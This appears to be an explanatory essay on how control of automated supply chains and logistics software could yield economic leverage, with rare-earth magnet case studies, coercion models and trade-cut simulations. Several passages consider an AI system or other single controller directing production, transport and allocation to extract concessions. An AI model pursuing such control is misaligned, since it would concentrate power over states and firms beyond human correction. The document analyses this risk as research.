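# Economic leverage from control of automated global supply chains

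## What it means to control supply chains, and what autonomous logistics adds

A supply chain is the series of firms, machines and carriers that turns raw material into a finished good and brings it to a user. A party that can direct an important part of the chain can sometimes get money or policy concessions from others in return for keeping it running. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives early examples such as the Medici bank's influence over Renaissance politics and Britain's use of its trade dominance. Its current examples include American limits on access to financial markets and Chinese threats to restrict rare earths.

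Software already makes some of the decisions that keep goods moving. If one state, company, small group or AI system could direct that software across most industries and countries at once, it could perhaps extract concessions from everyone who depends on those goods. No one can do this today. Whether anyone ever could, or would gain much by it, depends first on what "control" of a supply chain means.

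### From ore to motor

Electric car motors usually depend on magnets. An average car's motor contains 1 to 2 kilograms of them, according to the Government of Canada's *Critical minerals value chains*. Most are an alloy of iron, boron and neodymium. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 elements that are fairly plentiful in the ground but hard to separate from one another.

The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* describes the stages of producing rare earth magnets. Miners extract the ore, and a plant crushes, mills and concentrates it. A chemical plant then separates the concentrate into individual oxides, which is the technically demanding step. Other plants turn the oxides into metal, the metal into alloy powder and the powder into magnets. Manufacturers must qualify a magnet before they build it into their products, as the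 mining-trade writer Charles Pitts points out. The magnet then goes into a motor, the motor into a car, and the car to a buyer. Each of these movements from a producer to a user is a *resource flow*, whether what moves is a material, a part, a fuel or a finished good.

People make three kinds of decisions along a supply chain. Production decisions determine what to make and how much, such as whether a refinery separates more dysprosium this quarter or whether a plant makes magnets for car motors or for wind turbines. Transport decisions determine which trucks, ports and ships to use, and when. Allocation decisions determine who receives how much, when and on what terms. In ordinary times, prices and contracts determine most allocation, and hardly anyone thinks of it as a decision. In a shortage, a magnet maker with orders from three carmakers and enough stock for two has to decide who gets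 how much.

Different parties usually make these decisions. According to the IEA, China accounted for 60% of the mining of magnet rare earths in 2024, 91% of the refining and 94% of the manufacture of permanent magnets, which gives its firms and ministries strong control over production. But the ships that carry those magnets to Europe may be owned and registered elsewhere. According to *Maritime and other transport*, from UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), the owners with the largest fleets at the start of 2026 were Greek, Chinese and Japanese, while the largest ship registers were those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands.

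### Who counts as a controller

A *controller* is whoever can give effective orders to production, transport or allocation systems, whether or not they own them. A statutory definition on the legal site FindLaw is similar. It defines control as the power to decide important matters in an entity, whether through shares, board seats, contracts, informal arrangements or "other means".

Four relations to an asset are easily confused: ownership, legal authority, operation and command of its software. Shipping separates them more clearly than most industries. Greek shipowners held 16.4% of the world's carrying capacity in January 2025, in 5,124 vessels, as the Greek news site ot.gr (2025) reported from UNCTAD's annual review. Only 562 of those ships flew the Greek flag. A ship is subject to the law of the state where its owner registers it, so foreign governments have legal authority over most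 of the Greek fleet, at least in the first instance. A company that charters one of these ships for a few years operates it, telling the captain where to sail and what to load, without owning the ship or having legal authority over it. Someone with the right access to the software that controls a vessel's engine, or that assigns berths and cranes in a port, might halt the cargo without having any of the other three relations to the ship or port. The simplest way to do this is *remote disabling*, which means stopping or degrading a machine by a software command from elsewhere.

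The law can give a state extensive control over a business it does not own. In the United States, the Department of Commerce may issue allocation orders. *Allocation Actions*, in the government's online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), describes three types. Applied to an American magnet plant, a "set-aside" would require the plant to reserve capacity for defence orders it has not yet received. A "directive" could make it stop making one product, or divert output from one purpose to another. An "allotment" would cap the quantity of a material that anyone may use for a particular purpose. The company must accept the order and may not charge more because of it.

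The same rules limit this power. The department may use allocation orders only when its milder power to put defence orders first would not secure enough supply for national defence, or would itself cause severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. It may not ration goods at the retail level. It may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the Secretary of Commerce finds in writing that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and the President approves the finding. The power also extends only as far as American jurisdiction, which leaves out much of the supply chain for a motor with a Chinese magnet and a Liberian-registered carrier.

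### Denial, allocation and leverage

*Denial* means stopping a flow to a target. *Allocation* here means deciding who receives how much, when and on what terms while the flow continues. (The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) uses the word more broadly, for any official control of distribution for national defence.) Recent Chinese policy includes both. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which is denial. It later suspended the ban, and Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 27 January 2027. The general licensing rules for these minerals stayed in force, so officials can still allocate supply by approving, delaying or refusing individual shipments.

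The motor's magnets also came under licensing in April 2025, when China put export controls on seven heavy rare earths and related magnets. According to the IEA, exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers ran their plants below capacity or shut them temporarily. China then granted licences and exports recovered. The controls formally allocated supply throughout, but a carmaker with no magnets in May was in effect denied them. The difference between allocation and denial may depend on how long officials take to process a licence application.

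A *chokepoint* is a place, firm, process or system that a flow must pass through and that nobody can replace quickly. The word used to mean narrow sea passages such as the Strait of Hormuz or the Suez Canal, but the Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* extends it to concentrations of production, infrastructure, capital and data. For Clayton and colleagues, a chokepoint must account for a dominant share of the input in the target's economy, and alternatives must be hard to find. By this test, magnet making is a much better chokepoint than mining, because 40% of mining output already comes from outside China. Most industries are not chokepoints.

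*Leverage* is the ability to obtain a concession by threatening an action that would hurt the target more than the party making the threat. Headline figures often cover only one side of this comparison. The IEA estimates that the wider controls China announced in October 2025, if applied in full, would put at risk downstream production worth USD 6.5 trillion a year outside China. This figure measures exposure, or how much industry a threat could affect. It does not show how much buyers would lose after drawing on stocks and redesigning products, or how much China would lose from reduced sales and its trading partners' reprisals. China suspended the October controls in November 2025, and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* gives 10 January as the suspension's new end date.

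They would also have broadened what counts as a controller. One rule required a licence for trade in parts made anywhere in the world if they contained Chinese rare earths or if their makers had used Chinese technology. A motor assembled in Mexico for a German firm could have fallen under it. China would not have owned that motor or had a machine that could stop it, but foreign firms would still have had a reason to comply because they needed the next shipment of magnets.

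### The layers of autonomous logistics

*Autonomous logistics* is the storage, transport and dispatch of goods in which software makes most decisions and machines do most of the handling. It can be divided into three layers. The bottom layer consists of the machines that move goods, such as warehouse robots, automated cranes and driverless trucks. The middle layer is dispatch software, which gives each machine its next job and route. The top layer consists of planning systems that work out what to reorder, what to produce and which customer's order to fill first, sometimes across several firms.

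Research on supply chain automation is most advanced for the narrowest decisions. *Will bots take over the supply chain? (2021)* classifies automated systems by the scope of the decisions they make. Some handle single processes, such as data entry or negotiating one purchase. Others coordinate day-to-day operations, for instance by matching production schedules to stock levels. Systems that assemble a whole chain from separate firms are the closest to allocation on a global scale, but at that time they had been studied the least.

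Agents built on large language models have since widened the range of decisions that companies can delegate. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, from spotting a supplier at risk, through replenishing stock and planning transport, to coordinating several decision-makers at once. It mentions that Walmart uses agents from Pactum AI to negotiate with a long tail of its suppliers. It also distinguishes an agent's authority, which is the set of decisions it may take, from its autonomy, which is how independently it takes them.

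Authority probably matters most for leverage. A simple program that can release or hold every magnet shipment from a port gives its controller more bargaining power than a sophisticated agent that reorders cardboard. In the scheme that Trumpler and colleagues use, a person still sets the goal at every level of autonomy, even where the software interprets it and breaks it into tasks. That person would then be the controller. *Gradual Disempowerment (2025)* allows for another outcome, in which people hand over so much that power effectively passes to the AI systems, though it also notes that individual humans still guided most economic activity when it came out.

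For someone seeking leverage, these layers would mainly reduce the number of people needed to carry out an order. A minister who wants to slow one foreign carmaker's supply of magnets today needs customs officers, clerks, dock workers and shippers to act on the instruction, and any of them may leak it, bungle it or refuse. A controller of dispatch and planning software could, in principle, move that carmaker down the queue by a few days at every warehouse at once and call it a scheduling problem. The controller would also have more information. *Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain for AI, describes how states with jurisdiction over the central points of a network can deny access to those points and gather information from what passes through them. Planning software holds this kind of information, including who is short of what and how long they can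 last.

Owning the operating system of an automated fleet does not necessarily give a company control of the physical throughput, although *Identifying the Gatekeepers of the Automated Value Chain*, a post on a consultant's blog, asserts that it does. A vendor may have no live connection to machines it has sold, and the operator may be able to disconnect them or drive them manually. People also remain involved by design. *The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes managers who investigate anomalies and decide when to accept, modify or overrule a recommendation. Joining the layers together also doesn't guarantee that the whole system will respond as intended. *Assured autonomy (2025)* warns that locally sensible actions in supply chains, taken with delays and under uncertainty, can make the entire system unstable. A controller's order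 might therefore cause a cascade of unintended shortages, some of them in the controller's own country.

### The claim and its four conditions

The claim to examine is that a single controller of production, transport and allocation decisions could have bargaining power over states and firms that no supplier of a single good has had.

The buyer of a single good can look elsewhere, and its *outside option* (the best it can do if the relationship ends) limits what the seller can demand. But looking elsewhere takes other goods. A country that wants its own magnet industry needs separation cells, alloy casters and presses, and the IEA notes that few firms outside China make such equipment and that delivery can take several years. If the same controller decides who gets the magnets, who gets the presses and which ships carry either, the buyer depends on that controller even to build an alternative.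 Clayton and colleagues similarly argue that joint threats over many relationships are stronger than a threat over one. They cite China's packages of loans, infrastructure and goods for developing countries, where a borrower that defaults risks losing all of them at once.

People who study AI and *power concentration*, a shift of decisive political or economic power to very few people or organisations, have a similar worry. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, suggest that an actor in control of indispensable AI infrastructure could use it to dictate terms to governments and industries. They call power concentration "extreme" only when a majority of people lose power in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* points out that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment,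 and that anyone who proposes a path to either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. For supply chains, this means showing that four conditions hold.

1. Command is really unified. Orders from one source take effect across production, transport and allocation, and the firms, crews and governments in between do not block them.
2. Targets cannot substitute in time. They run out of stocks before they can find another supplier, another route or another design.
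3. A cut-off hurts the target more than the controller.
4. The controller is safe from seizure and retaliation. Targets cannot simply take over the factories, ships and warehouses on their own soil, or strike back at something the controller needs.

China's hold on magnets is about as strong as anyone's on a single industrial good, but it meets these conditions unevenly. It does best on substitution, because capacity outside China, including planned expansions, would cover well below 20% of the magnets that the IEA expects users outside China to need in 2035. China's command is strong within its borders but depends on foreign compliance beyond them. The balance of losses is disputed, and retaliation is an ordinary part of the relationship. Voice of America, for example, reported the latest suspension alongside an American plan for a 20% tariff on China.

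No controller comes close to meeting all four for supply chains in general. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Income is a poor proxy for leverage, since a small firm can control a chokepoint, but it gives an idea of how far anyone is from directing supply chains as a whole.

There is no actual case to study, so the evidence comes from several partial sources. Economic models and simulated trade cut-offs cover substitution and which side loses more, but they mostly assume that the controller can carry out its threat. Companies and governments that once controlled oil transport or shipping show how unified such command was and what ended it, though people did the work that software would do now. The rare-earth licences and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 are real uses of leverage,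 but they involve only one group of materials and one stretch of water. Automated ports and warehouses show who can currently give orders to machines, and disputes over equipment abroad bear on whether a host country can seize it. Experiments with AI agents test whether software can run a supply chain competently, usually a small simulated one. Only the scenarios of an AI-run economy, which are arguments rather than observed cases, combine all four conditions.

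## Economic models: when control of an input gives leverage

Most research on economic leverage goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Hirschman described two ways trade adds to a state's power. The *supply effect* is that imports give a state more of the goods it needs, above all for war, than it could produce alone. The *influence effect* comes from the ability to stop trading. If a small country sells most of its crops to one large neighbour and would struggle to find other buyers, the neighbour can ask for something in return for continuing to buy them. The same trade can strengthen a state through one effect and weaken it through the other. An oil importer, for example, gets fuel for its army but also gives the exporter influence.

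A large volume of trade does not create dependence by itself. A country that buys all its wheat from one neighbour depends little on that neighbour if it could buy from ten others next month at almost the same price. Hirschman advised smaller countries not to do too much of their trade with any single great power, advice that Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) quote with approval in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. He also devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is. According to Maggiori's (2026) lecture slides, *Geoeconomics*, economists went on to use the index to measure the market power of firms and lost sight of its connection to the power of countries. Political scientists kept reading Hirschman's book, which is partly why Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, points out that the study of geoeconomics is not new.

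Hirschman's index counts shares of trade but leaves out how good the alternatives are. A supplier with a 60% share gets the same score whether or not its product can be replaced.

### Hubs: cutting off and looking in

In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the study of leverage from pairs of countries to networks. Networks for payments or data tend to run through a few hubs, because users want to join the system that others already use. Farrell and Newman call the power to deny access to a hub the *chokepoint effect*, and the power to read what passes through it the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, shows both effects. The United States used SWIFT's data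 to trace terrorist finance after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

The panopticon effect matters to the economics because it helps a controller judge how much to demand. In the models below, the controller makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for exactly the most the target will accept, which requires knowing how well the target could manage without the input. The models assume the controller knows this. A real government usually has to guess, and if it asks for too much, the target refuses. A controller that ran the planning software of the target's own firms would have to guess much less.

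In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Farrell and Newman argue that the United States had such hubs largely to itself for two decades but no longer does. Farrell's newsletter post *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes the article's main evidence, which is that after China restricted rare earths, Washington hurried to make a deal and scaled back some of its own threats. If several states hold hubs, each has to expect retaliation in kind. The economists' work is less useful here because Clayton and colleagues assume one dominant power and list rivalry between several as an open question.

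### Joining threats together

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, start from the fact that courts cannot fully enforce many international deals. In their model, a buyer orders an input, receives it, and then decides whether to pay. If it doesn't pay, the supplier recovers only part of the money. The buyer has a reason to pay because it could lose future deliveries, so a supplier accepts an order only if the buyer would gain less by not paying than it would lose by never trading with that supplier again.

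Suppose that a developing country wants a loan of 10 from a Chinese bank. Access to future loans is worth 6 to it, and access to Chinese machinery is worth 20. (The numbers are made up, but the set-up follows the paper's treatment of China's Belt and Road lending.) A bank acting alone would refuse, because the borrower could gain 10 by defaulting and lose only 6. If the Chinese government can get the bank and the machinery makers to cut off a defaulter together, the borrower would lose 26 by defaulting, so the bank can make the loan. This is a *joint threat*, and it leaves the borrower better off at first, because it can now borrow money that nobody would have lent it before.

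China can then demand something in return for the improvement. The most it can demand depends on the borrower's *participation constraint*, which is that accepting the deal and meeting the demand must leave the borrower at least as well off as refusing. The demand may be money, a mark-up on the machinery, a tariff, a limit on trade with someone else, or a political concession such as not recognising Taiwan. Clayton and colleagues call a country that can coordinate threats of this kind a *hegemon*, and they call the largest loss a target would accept the hegemon's "micro-power".

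A demand can help the hegemon far more than it hurts the target. The paper's example is American pressure on European firms to stop using telecommunications equipment from China's Huawei. Such equipment is more useful the more other firms use it, so each firm that gave it up made it less attractive to the rest, including firms that Washington could not pressure. A controller of supply chains could similarly ask a steelmaker not to supply a foreign magnet-press factory. The steelmaker would lose one customer, but the countries hoping to buy presses to end their dependence on the controller would remain dependent.

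This is also a reason to press firms, which weigh only their own costs, instead of governments, which would consider the wider damage. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find in a companion paper that coercing a government gives up some of this advantage but may bring in domestic firms that the hegemon couldn't reach directly.

In the main version of the framework, a target that refuses an offer is no worse off than before the offer, so the coercion is mild. In the later paper on fragmentation, a target that refuses loses inputs it already has. Leverage over supply chains looks much more like the later version.

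### American pressure on ASML

Maggiori uses the Dutch company ASML to show how the participation constraint works. ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. It buys from American suppliers and sells to Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC. The American government wants ASML to stop selling to China but has no direct authority over a Dutch firm. However, it can threaten to apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

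ASML therefore compares what it would lose by giving up its Chinese customers with what it would lose by giving up unhindered access to American technology. If the Chinese sales were worth 20 and the access were worth 60, it would comply, and Washington could have demanded concessions worth up to 40 more. If the sales were worth 70, it would refuse. The size of the American economy and the share of ASML's spending that goes to American suppliers don't enter the comparison, so even a cheap component can give Washington enough leverage if the machine cannot work without it.

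ASML's own statements are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Maggiori and his co-authors used language models to extract reports of economic pressure from earnings calls and analysts' reports. For 2021 to 2025, they found that export controls had reduced ASML's sales to China. But the United States and the Netherlands both imposed the controls, and a Dutch firm has to obey Dutch law whether or not the United States threatens it. The target of American pressure may have been the Dutch government rather than ASML.

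More generally, the fragmentation model captures what the target would lose from a cutoff but leaves out most of what the hegemon would lose, and leverage depends on both. Each target in the model is one of countless identical small firms, so the hegemon loses nothing by cutting one off, and the threat is automatically credible. ASML is not small in this sense, because American chipmakers need its machines too and its American suppliers would lose a major customer.

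### What it costs to lose a supplier

The cost to the target depends on three quantities. Suppose a manufacturer buys an input, such as magnets, from several suppliers, and these purchases together form a bundle. The first quantity is *w*, the controller's share of spending on the bundle. The second is the *elasticity of substitution*, *s*, which measures how easily a user can replace one input or supplier with another. A higher *s* means replacement is easier. The third is the bundle's share of the cost of the final product.

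If *s* is above 1, losing the controller multiplies the cost of the bundle by

(1 − *w*)^(−1/(*s* − 1)).

The cost rises because the remaining suppliers' goods are imperfect replacements. The manufacturer can still get the same result, but it has to buy more of them, and disproportionately more as the choice narrows. With *s* = 3 the exponent is −1/2, so a controller with half the supply multiplies the cost by 1.41, one with 90% by 3.16, and one with 99% by 10.

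The effect on the final product is smaller. Suppose the bundle makes up 10% of the product's cost and the manufacturer spends the same share of its budget on each kind of input, whatever the prices (the Cobb-Douglas case). The product's cost is then multiplied by the bundle's factor to the power of 0.1. The table adds the elasticities that Clayton and colleagues use for trade in financial services (1.78) and in everything else (6).

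| Controller's share of the bundle | Bundle cost multiplied by, *s* = 3 | Product cost rises by, *s* = 3 | Product cost rises by, *s* = 6 | Product cost rises by, *s* = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 | 3.5% | 1.4% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 3.16 | 12% | 4.7% | 34% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% | 9.6% | 80% |

Raising control of an input from 90% to 99% adds as much leverage, in logarithms, as raising it from zero to 90%, because each step removes nine-tenths of the supply that was left. It also adds more leverage than going from 50% to 90%, even though it covers fewer percentage points. The elasticity of substitution matters just as much. A controller with half of a hard-to-replace service can do about as much damage as one with 99% of an ordinary good.

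When *s* is 1 or less, the formula does not apply. No output is then possible at any price if any input is missing, so a supplier of 1% can stop production as completely as a supplier of 99%. This is a fair description of a car plant that has run out of one type of chip, but not of the same plant two years later, when engineers have redesigned the part. The elasticity for the same good can be close to zero this month and well above 1 in five years. Clayton and colleagues aim to describe the medium run, in which firms can rearrange their purchases among existing suppliers but countries cannot build new industries. Their figures therefore leave out the first weeks of a cut-off, when a threat is probably most frightening.

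### Checking the formula against the authors' measure

Clayton and colleagues derive the same cost formula for a basket of foreign inputs, but they measure power by the share of profit that the target would lose. How much a cost increase reduces profit depends on how quickly returns diminish as a firm grows. With their setting of 0.8, each 1% rise in costs reduces profits by about 4%, so the 12% cost increase in the table would reduce profits by about 37%. In a simple version of their model, profits are a fifth of national income, so this loss is roughly 7% of income.

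The model also allows for domestic production, which affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the manufacturer buys half of its magnets at home and half abroad, and the controller has 90% of the foreign half. Suppose also, as in the paper, that home and foreign magnets replace one another half as easily as magnets from different foreign countries do, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 1.5. The product's cost then rises by about 5% instead of 12%. Even a controller with every foreign magnet could raise it by only about 15%, whereas the simple formula gives an infinite increase.

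Leverage therefore shows the full steep rise near total control only if the target has no production of its own, or if the controller can also stop the factories inside the target's borders. Ordinary trade restrictions can't stop those factories, but control of the software that runs them might, if the host government were unable to take the factories back.

### When joint control is worth more than its parts

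Suppose three firms each supply 30% of the magnets and small producers supply the rest. With *s* = 3, losing one of the three raises the cost of the bundle by about 20%. Three such increases compounded would multiply the cost by 1.7, but losing all three firms at once multiplies it by 3.16, because the firms were the buyer's main alternatives to one another. Clayton and colleagues make the same point with natural gas. Controlling one source gives little power because buyers can substitute gas from elsewhere, but a joint threat over all sources is very valuable.

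A controller gains more than the sum of its holdings when it controls goods that could replace one another, but not merely by controlling many different goods. A carmaker that needs both magnets and tyres has to stop if it loses either, so threatening both adds very little to the immediate loss. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the effects add up when measured in logarithms.

A buyer of imported magnets can switch to another seller, buy presses to make magnets domestically, or use a motor that needs no magnets. These alternatives normally limit what a magnet supplier can demand. A supplier that also controlled all the alternatives would remove that limit. This is the best economic argument that control across supply chains would differ in kind from a monopoly on one product.

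Joint threats over unrelated goods can still help with enforcement, since a borrower who wants machinery next year has more reason to repay a loan this year if defaulting would also cut off the machinery. This requires the suppliers to act together. A government can order its own companies to do so, though they won't comply perfectly, but it has to persuade foreign companies. Clayton and colleagues therefore limit their hegemon to threats involving its own firms and the firms that buy directly from them, because they considered longer chains of punishment unrealistic. Unified control of logistics software could weaken that objection, because a single dispatch system may serve firms that have never dealt with one another.

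### Targets prepare, and restraint can pay

Countries that expect coercion can act before it starts. In the simplest model in Clayton and colleagues, which concerns payment systems, every country knows that the hegemon will take all the gains from using its system, so every country bans that system and subsidises its own. This leaves the hegemon with no power. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark and do not expect it literally, but the general version of their model has the same tendency. Because each country ignores the damage that its withdrawal does to others, together they give up more trade than their security requires.

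A hegemon can gain by limiting how much it takes from countries that rely on it, provided they believe the limit will last. Suppose that using the hegemon's system is worth 100 to a country. The country's own system is worth 60 if it keeps developing it and 40 if it lets it decline. Once the country relies on the hegemon and its own system has declined, the hegemon can take 60 and leave it with 40. A country that expects this stays out and keeps its 60, and the hegemon gets nothing. If the hegemon could credibly promise to take only 20, the country would join and keep 80, and both would gain. The commitment problem is that the hegemon will be tempted to break this promise once the country depends on it. Clayton and colleagues suggest that organisations such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly serve to solve this problem by constraining the powerful countries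 that sponsor them.

A controller that nobody could punish would find such promises especially hard to make. Safety from retaliation makes a threat stronger once others depend on the controller, but it also gives them a reason not to become dependent. To attract foreign customers, an operator of automated ports might have to let them hold the override keys.

All this assumes that the targets see the danger in time. Private firms may see it and still not act, because each considers its own costs rather than the whole country's exposure. The hegemon can also encourage dependence by selling cheaply, which keeps foreign competitors small. On this view, it could be rational for China to subsidise its manufacturing exports. An automated supply chain with very low costs would attract customers in much the same way, even if nobody intended to make them dependent.

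More reassuringly, a little diversification can make an economy much more secure. The authors argue that an alternative provider with 10% of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure from a coalition that controls the rest of world finance. They describe the coalition's loss of power when its share falls from 90% to 80% as enormous. Under the simple formula, the loss it can inflict, measured in logarithms, falls by 30%. "Enormous" better describes a fall from 99% to 90%, which halves that loss.

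The new provider gains less power than the old one loses. If China went from nothing to 10% of the market in this example, its power would rise by less than a sixth of what the coalition lost. Buyers gain the difference, so a second supplier is useful even if it is no friendlier than the first.

### Would diversification work against a controller of transport?

Clayton and colleagues group transport with goods and other services, so they have no separate estimate for it. Their formula can give very different results depending on what a buyer loses when a carrier refuses service.

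Suppose freight makes up 5% of a product's cost and one controller runs 90% of the carriers. If the elasticity of substitution between carriers is 3, losing the controller's carriers raises the product's cost by about 6%. With a controller's share of 80%, the increase is about 4%. In this model, transport is an ordinary input of fairly minor importance.

But even when freight is cheap, losing it can also mean losing the goods it carries. Suppose instead that imported parts make up 30% of the product's cost, that the same controller carries 90% of them, and that the other carriers have no spare capacity. If the controller withdraws its service, the manufacturer has to manage with the parts that still arrive. With the same elasticity between parts, its costs rise by about 41%, or by 27% if the controller had carried 80% of the parts. The controller has this leverage without making any of the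 parts, and buying from another country doesn't help if the goods travel on the same ships.

Which calculation applies depends mostly on spare capacity. A tenth of the world's merchant fleet is far more than any small country needs, and its owners would divert ships for a higher fee. Modest diversification should therefore work very well against a threat to one such country. If the controller withdrew from fifty countries at once, the same ships could carry only a fraction of the cargo, and freight rates would rise sharply. The paper's formula omits this effect because it assumes that the target is too small to affect world prices. However, the controller would also lose the fifty countries' business and exports.

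Ports are harder to replace than ships. A country with one deep-water container terminal gains little from a contract with a second shipping line if the same controller assigns the berths and runs the cranes for both lines. To depend less on that controller, the country would need another terminal, a rail link through a neighbour, or staff who can work the cranes by hand.

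## Simulations: what cutting off trade would cost each side

The formulas for losing a supplier cover one buyer at a time and need an assumed share and elasticity. Simulations can instead start from an *input-output table*, a grid that records the value of what each industry sells to every other industry and to final buyers such as households. An international table lists each country's industries separately, so an economist can look up how much Mexican carmakers buy from the American steel industry.

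Economists can use the table to compare two countries' power by simulating a cut in trade between them. They let buyers and sellers look for other partners, then calculate how much each country can still produce. The country that loses the smaller share of its output counts as the more powerful. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) applies this method to every pair among 80 economies, for a total of 3,160 simulated cuts. It uses trade data for 2022 and divides each economy into 50 industries.

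### How the simulation works

Suppose Mexican firms buy 100 worth of steel from the United States. After the cut, 10 still gets through, because no sanction stops all trade. The Mexican buyers ask their other steel suppliers for more, in proportion to what they already buy from each, and the American mills approach their other customers in the same way. Bhattathiripad and Veetil assume that firms find no new partner for 30% of the displaced 90, which is 27.

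Prices do not change, so suppliers ration scarce goods among their customers, and no industry can produce more than it did before trade was cut off. These assumptions are meant to describe the short run, before anyone has built a new plant or agreed on a new price.

The losses then spread. Suppose a carmaker spends 10% of its input budget on electrical parts and receives only half of them. It loses 5% of its inputs by value, but the simulation treats inputs as complements, so its other inputs also become less useful. With the paper's settings, its effective supply of inputs falls by 9%. If wages and capital make up half of its costs, its output falls by nearly 5%. Its customers then receive fewer cars, and its other suppliers lose orders.

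### Lopsided losses

In the median pair, one country loses 4.4 times as large a share of its output as the other. About one pair in seven is close to balanced, and in nearly three in ten, the larger loss is at least ten times the smaller. The United States is the more powerful side in all 79 of its relationships, and China in 78 of its 79.

| Trade cut between | Loss to the weaker side | Loss to the stronger side |
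|---|---|---|
| Belarus and Russia | 14.2% | 0.6% or less |
| Vietnam and China | 11.5% | 0.4% |
| Mexico and the United States | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| Canada and the United States | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| China and the United States | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Russia and Germany | 0.95% | 0.57% |

The percentages are shares of gross output, which counts steel once when the mill sells it and again as part of a car made with it, so they are not percentages of GDP.

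Most of the imbalance comes from the difference in the sizes of the economies. In the median pair, one economy is about five times as large as the other, but their dollar losses differ only by a factor of about 1.3. A similar dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy, and the larger economy is the more powerful side in 94% of pairs. This advantage would not carry over to a company that controlled transport or production but had no large economy to absorb the loss.

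When two countries are of similar size, what they trade matters more. The American economy is only slightly larger than China's, but each dollar of trade lost between them reduces China's output about two and a half times as much as America's. Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but Korea is the weaker side because its factories need the fuel and ores it buys from Australia. Trade surpluses have almost no bearing on the result. The country with the surplus is the more powerful one in 54% of pairs, little better than chance.

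The size of the losses depends largely on the assumption that 30% of the displaced trade finds no new partner. Halving that share would roughly halve the losses. But the assumption affects both countries in a pair in much the same way, and when Bhattathiripad and Veetil varied it and their other settings, the same country remained the stronger side in at least 99% of pairs. Their results are therefore a much better guide to which country would lose more than to how much either would lose.

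### Do stronger countries impose the sanctions?

If the measure is valid, countries should mostly start sanctions against partners that would lose more than they would. Bhattathiripad and Veetil collected 45 decisions to restrict trade in goods between 1998 and 2022, and ran the simulation on trade data from the time of each. The country or coalition that acted first was the stronger side in 32 of 36 cases. In the other nine, a target was retaliating, and it was the stronger side in only three. They repeated the test on 185 episodes from the Global Sanctions Data Base, a record compiled by trade economists, and the sender was stronger in 170. When they excluded episodes with the United States or China among the senders, the sender was stronger in 94 of 109.

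This support is weaker than it looks because the larger economy is nearly always the more powerful one in the simulation, so a rule that large countries sanction small ones would probably fit the record about as well. The test also measures only who imposes sanctions, not whether the targets gave in.

India's action against China in 2020 and Pakistan's against India in 2019 were exceptions. Both countries acted from a much weaker position, after political or territorial shocks. Governments sometimes accept the larger loss, so a controller that relied only on the ratio of losses would misjudge them.

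China was also very slightly the weaker side when it acted against Japan in 2010, the year of their dispute over rare earths. The measure compares what each side would lose if all trade between them ended, but a government that wants leverage would rather cut off only the goods the other side cannot do without.

### Why a cheap part can stop an expensive product

Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization*, study disruptions of single goods. Their main result is that the loss in the first weeks or months can be many times the loss after the economy has adjusted.

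One example is integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion. If producing them becomes 5% less efficient, manufacturers can still get all the circuits they need in the long run, at a cost about 5% higher, so the economy loses about $25 billion. In the short run, there may be no extra circuits to buy at any price. If 5% of them are missing, manufacturers cannot make 5% of the products that contain them. Those products are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is about $250 billion. The short-run loss is larger because it depends on the value of everything made with the missing input, rather than on the cost of the input itself.

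The larger figure is an upper bound because some manufacturers may switch to a different supplier or to a design that doesn't need the circuit. Prices may also rise enough that the scarce circuits go to the most valuable products, in which case the loss would fall between the two figures.

There is some evidence that losses spread in this way. Elliott and Jackson cite research estimating that the 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan lowered the country's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. Damage within the affected areas accounted for less than 0.1 of that. They also cite evidence that firms find it hard to replace one input with another over a quarter, but somewhat easier over a year.

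Elliott and Jackson measure one country's power over another by the damage it can do to the target for each unit of damage to its own industries. A country therefore has a lot of power if much of the target's production depends on an industry that adds little value at home, and if stopping that industry would cause few further losses at home. Their example is China's production of rare-earth metals and magnets. Two countries can each have this kind of power over the other through different goods. China could be the weaker side in a complete break with the United States and still do great damage by withholding magnets.

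The trade-power simulation would largely miss this. With its settings, a carmaker that lost half of an input worth 1% of its input budget would reduce its output by only about 0.5%, again assuming that wages and capital are half of its costs. But if the input is a magnet that every motor needs, the carmaker would lose half of its production once its stocks ran out. The simulation also treats all goods within each of its 50 industries as interchangeable, so other goods from the same industry can in effect replace the missing magnets. For both reasons, it underestimates threats over small, specialised inputs, which are a controller's most promising threats.

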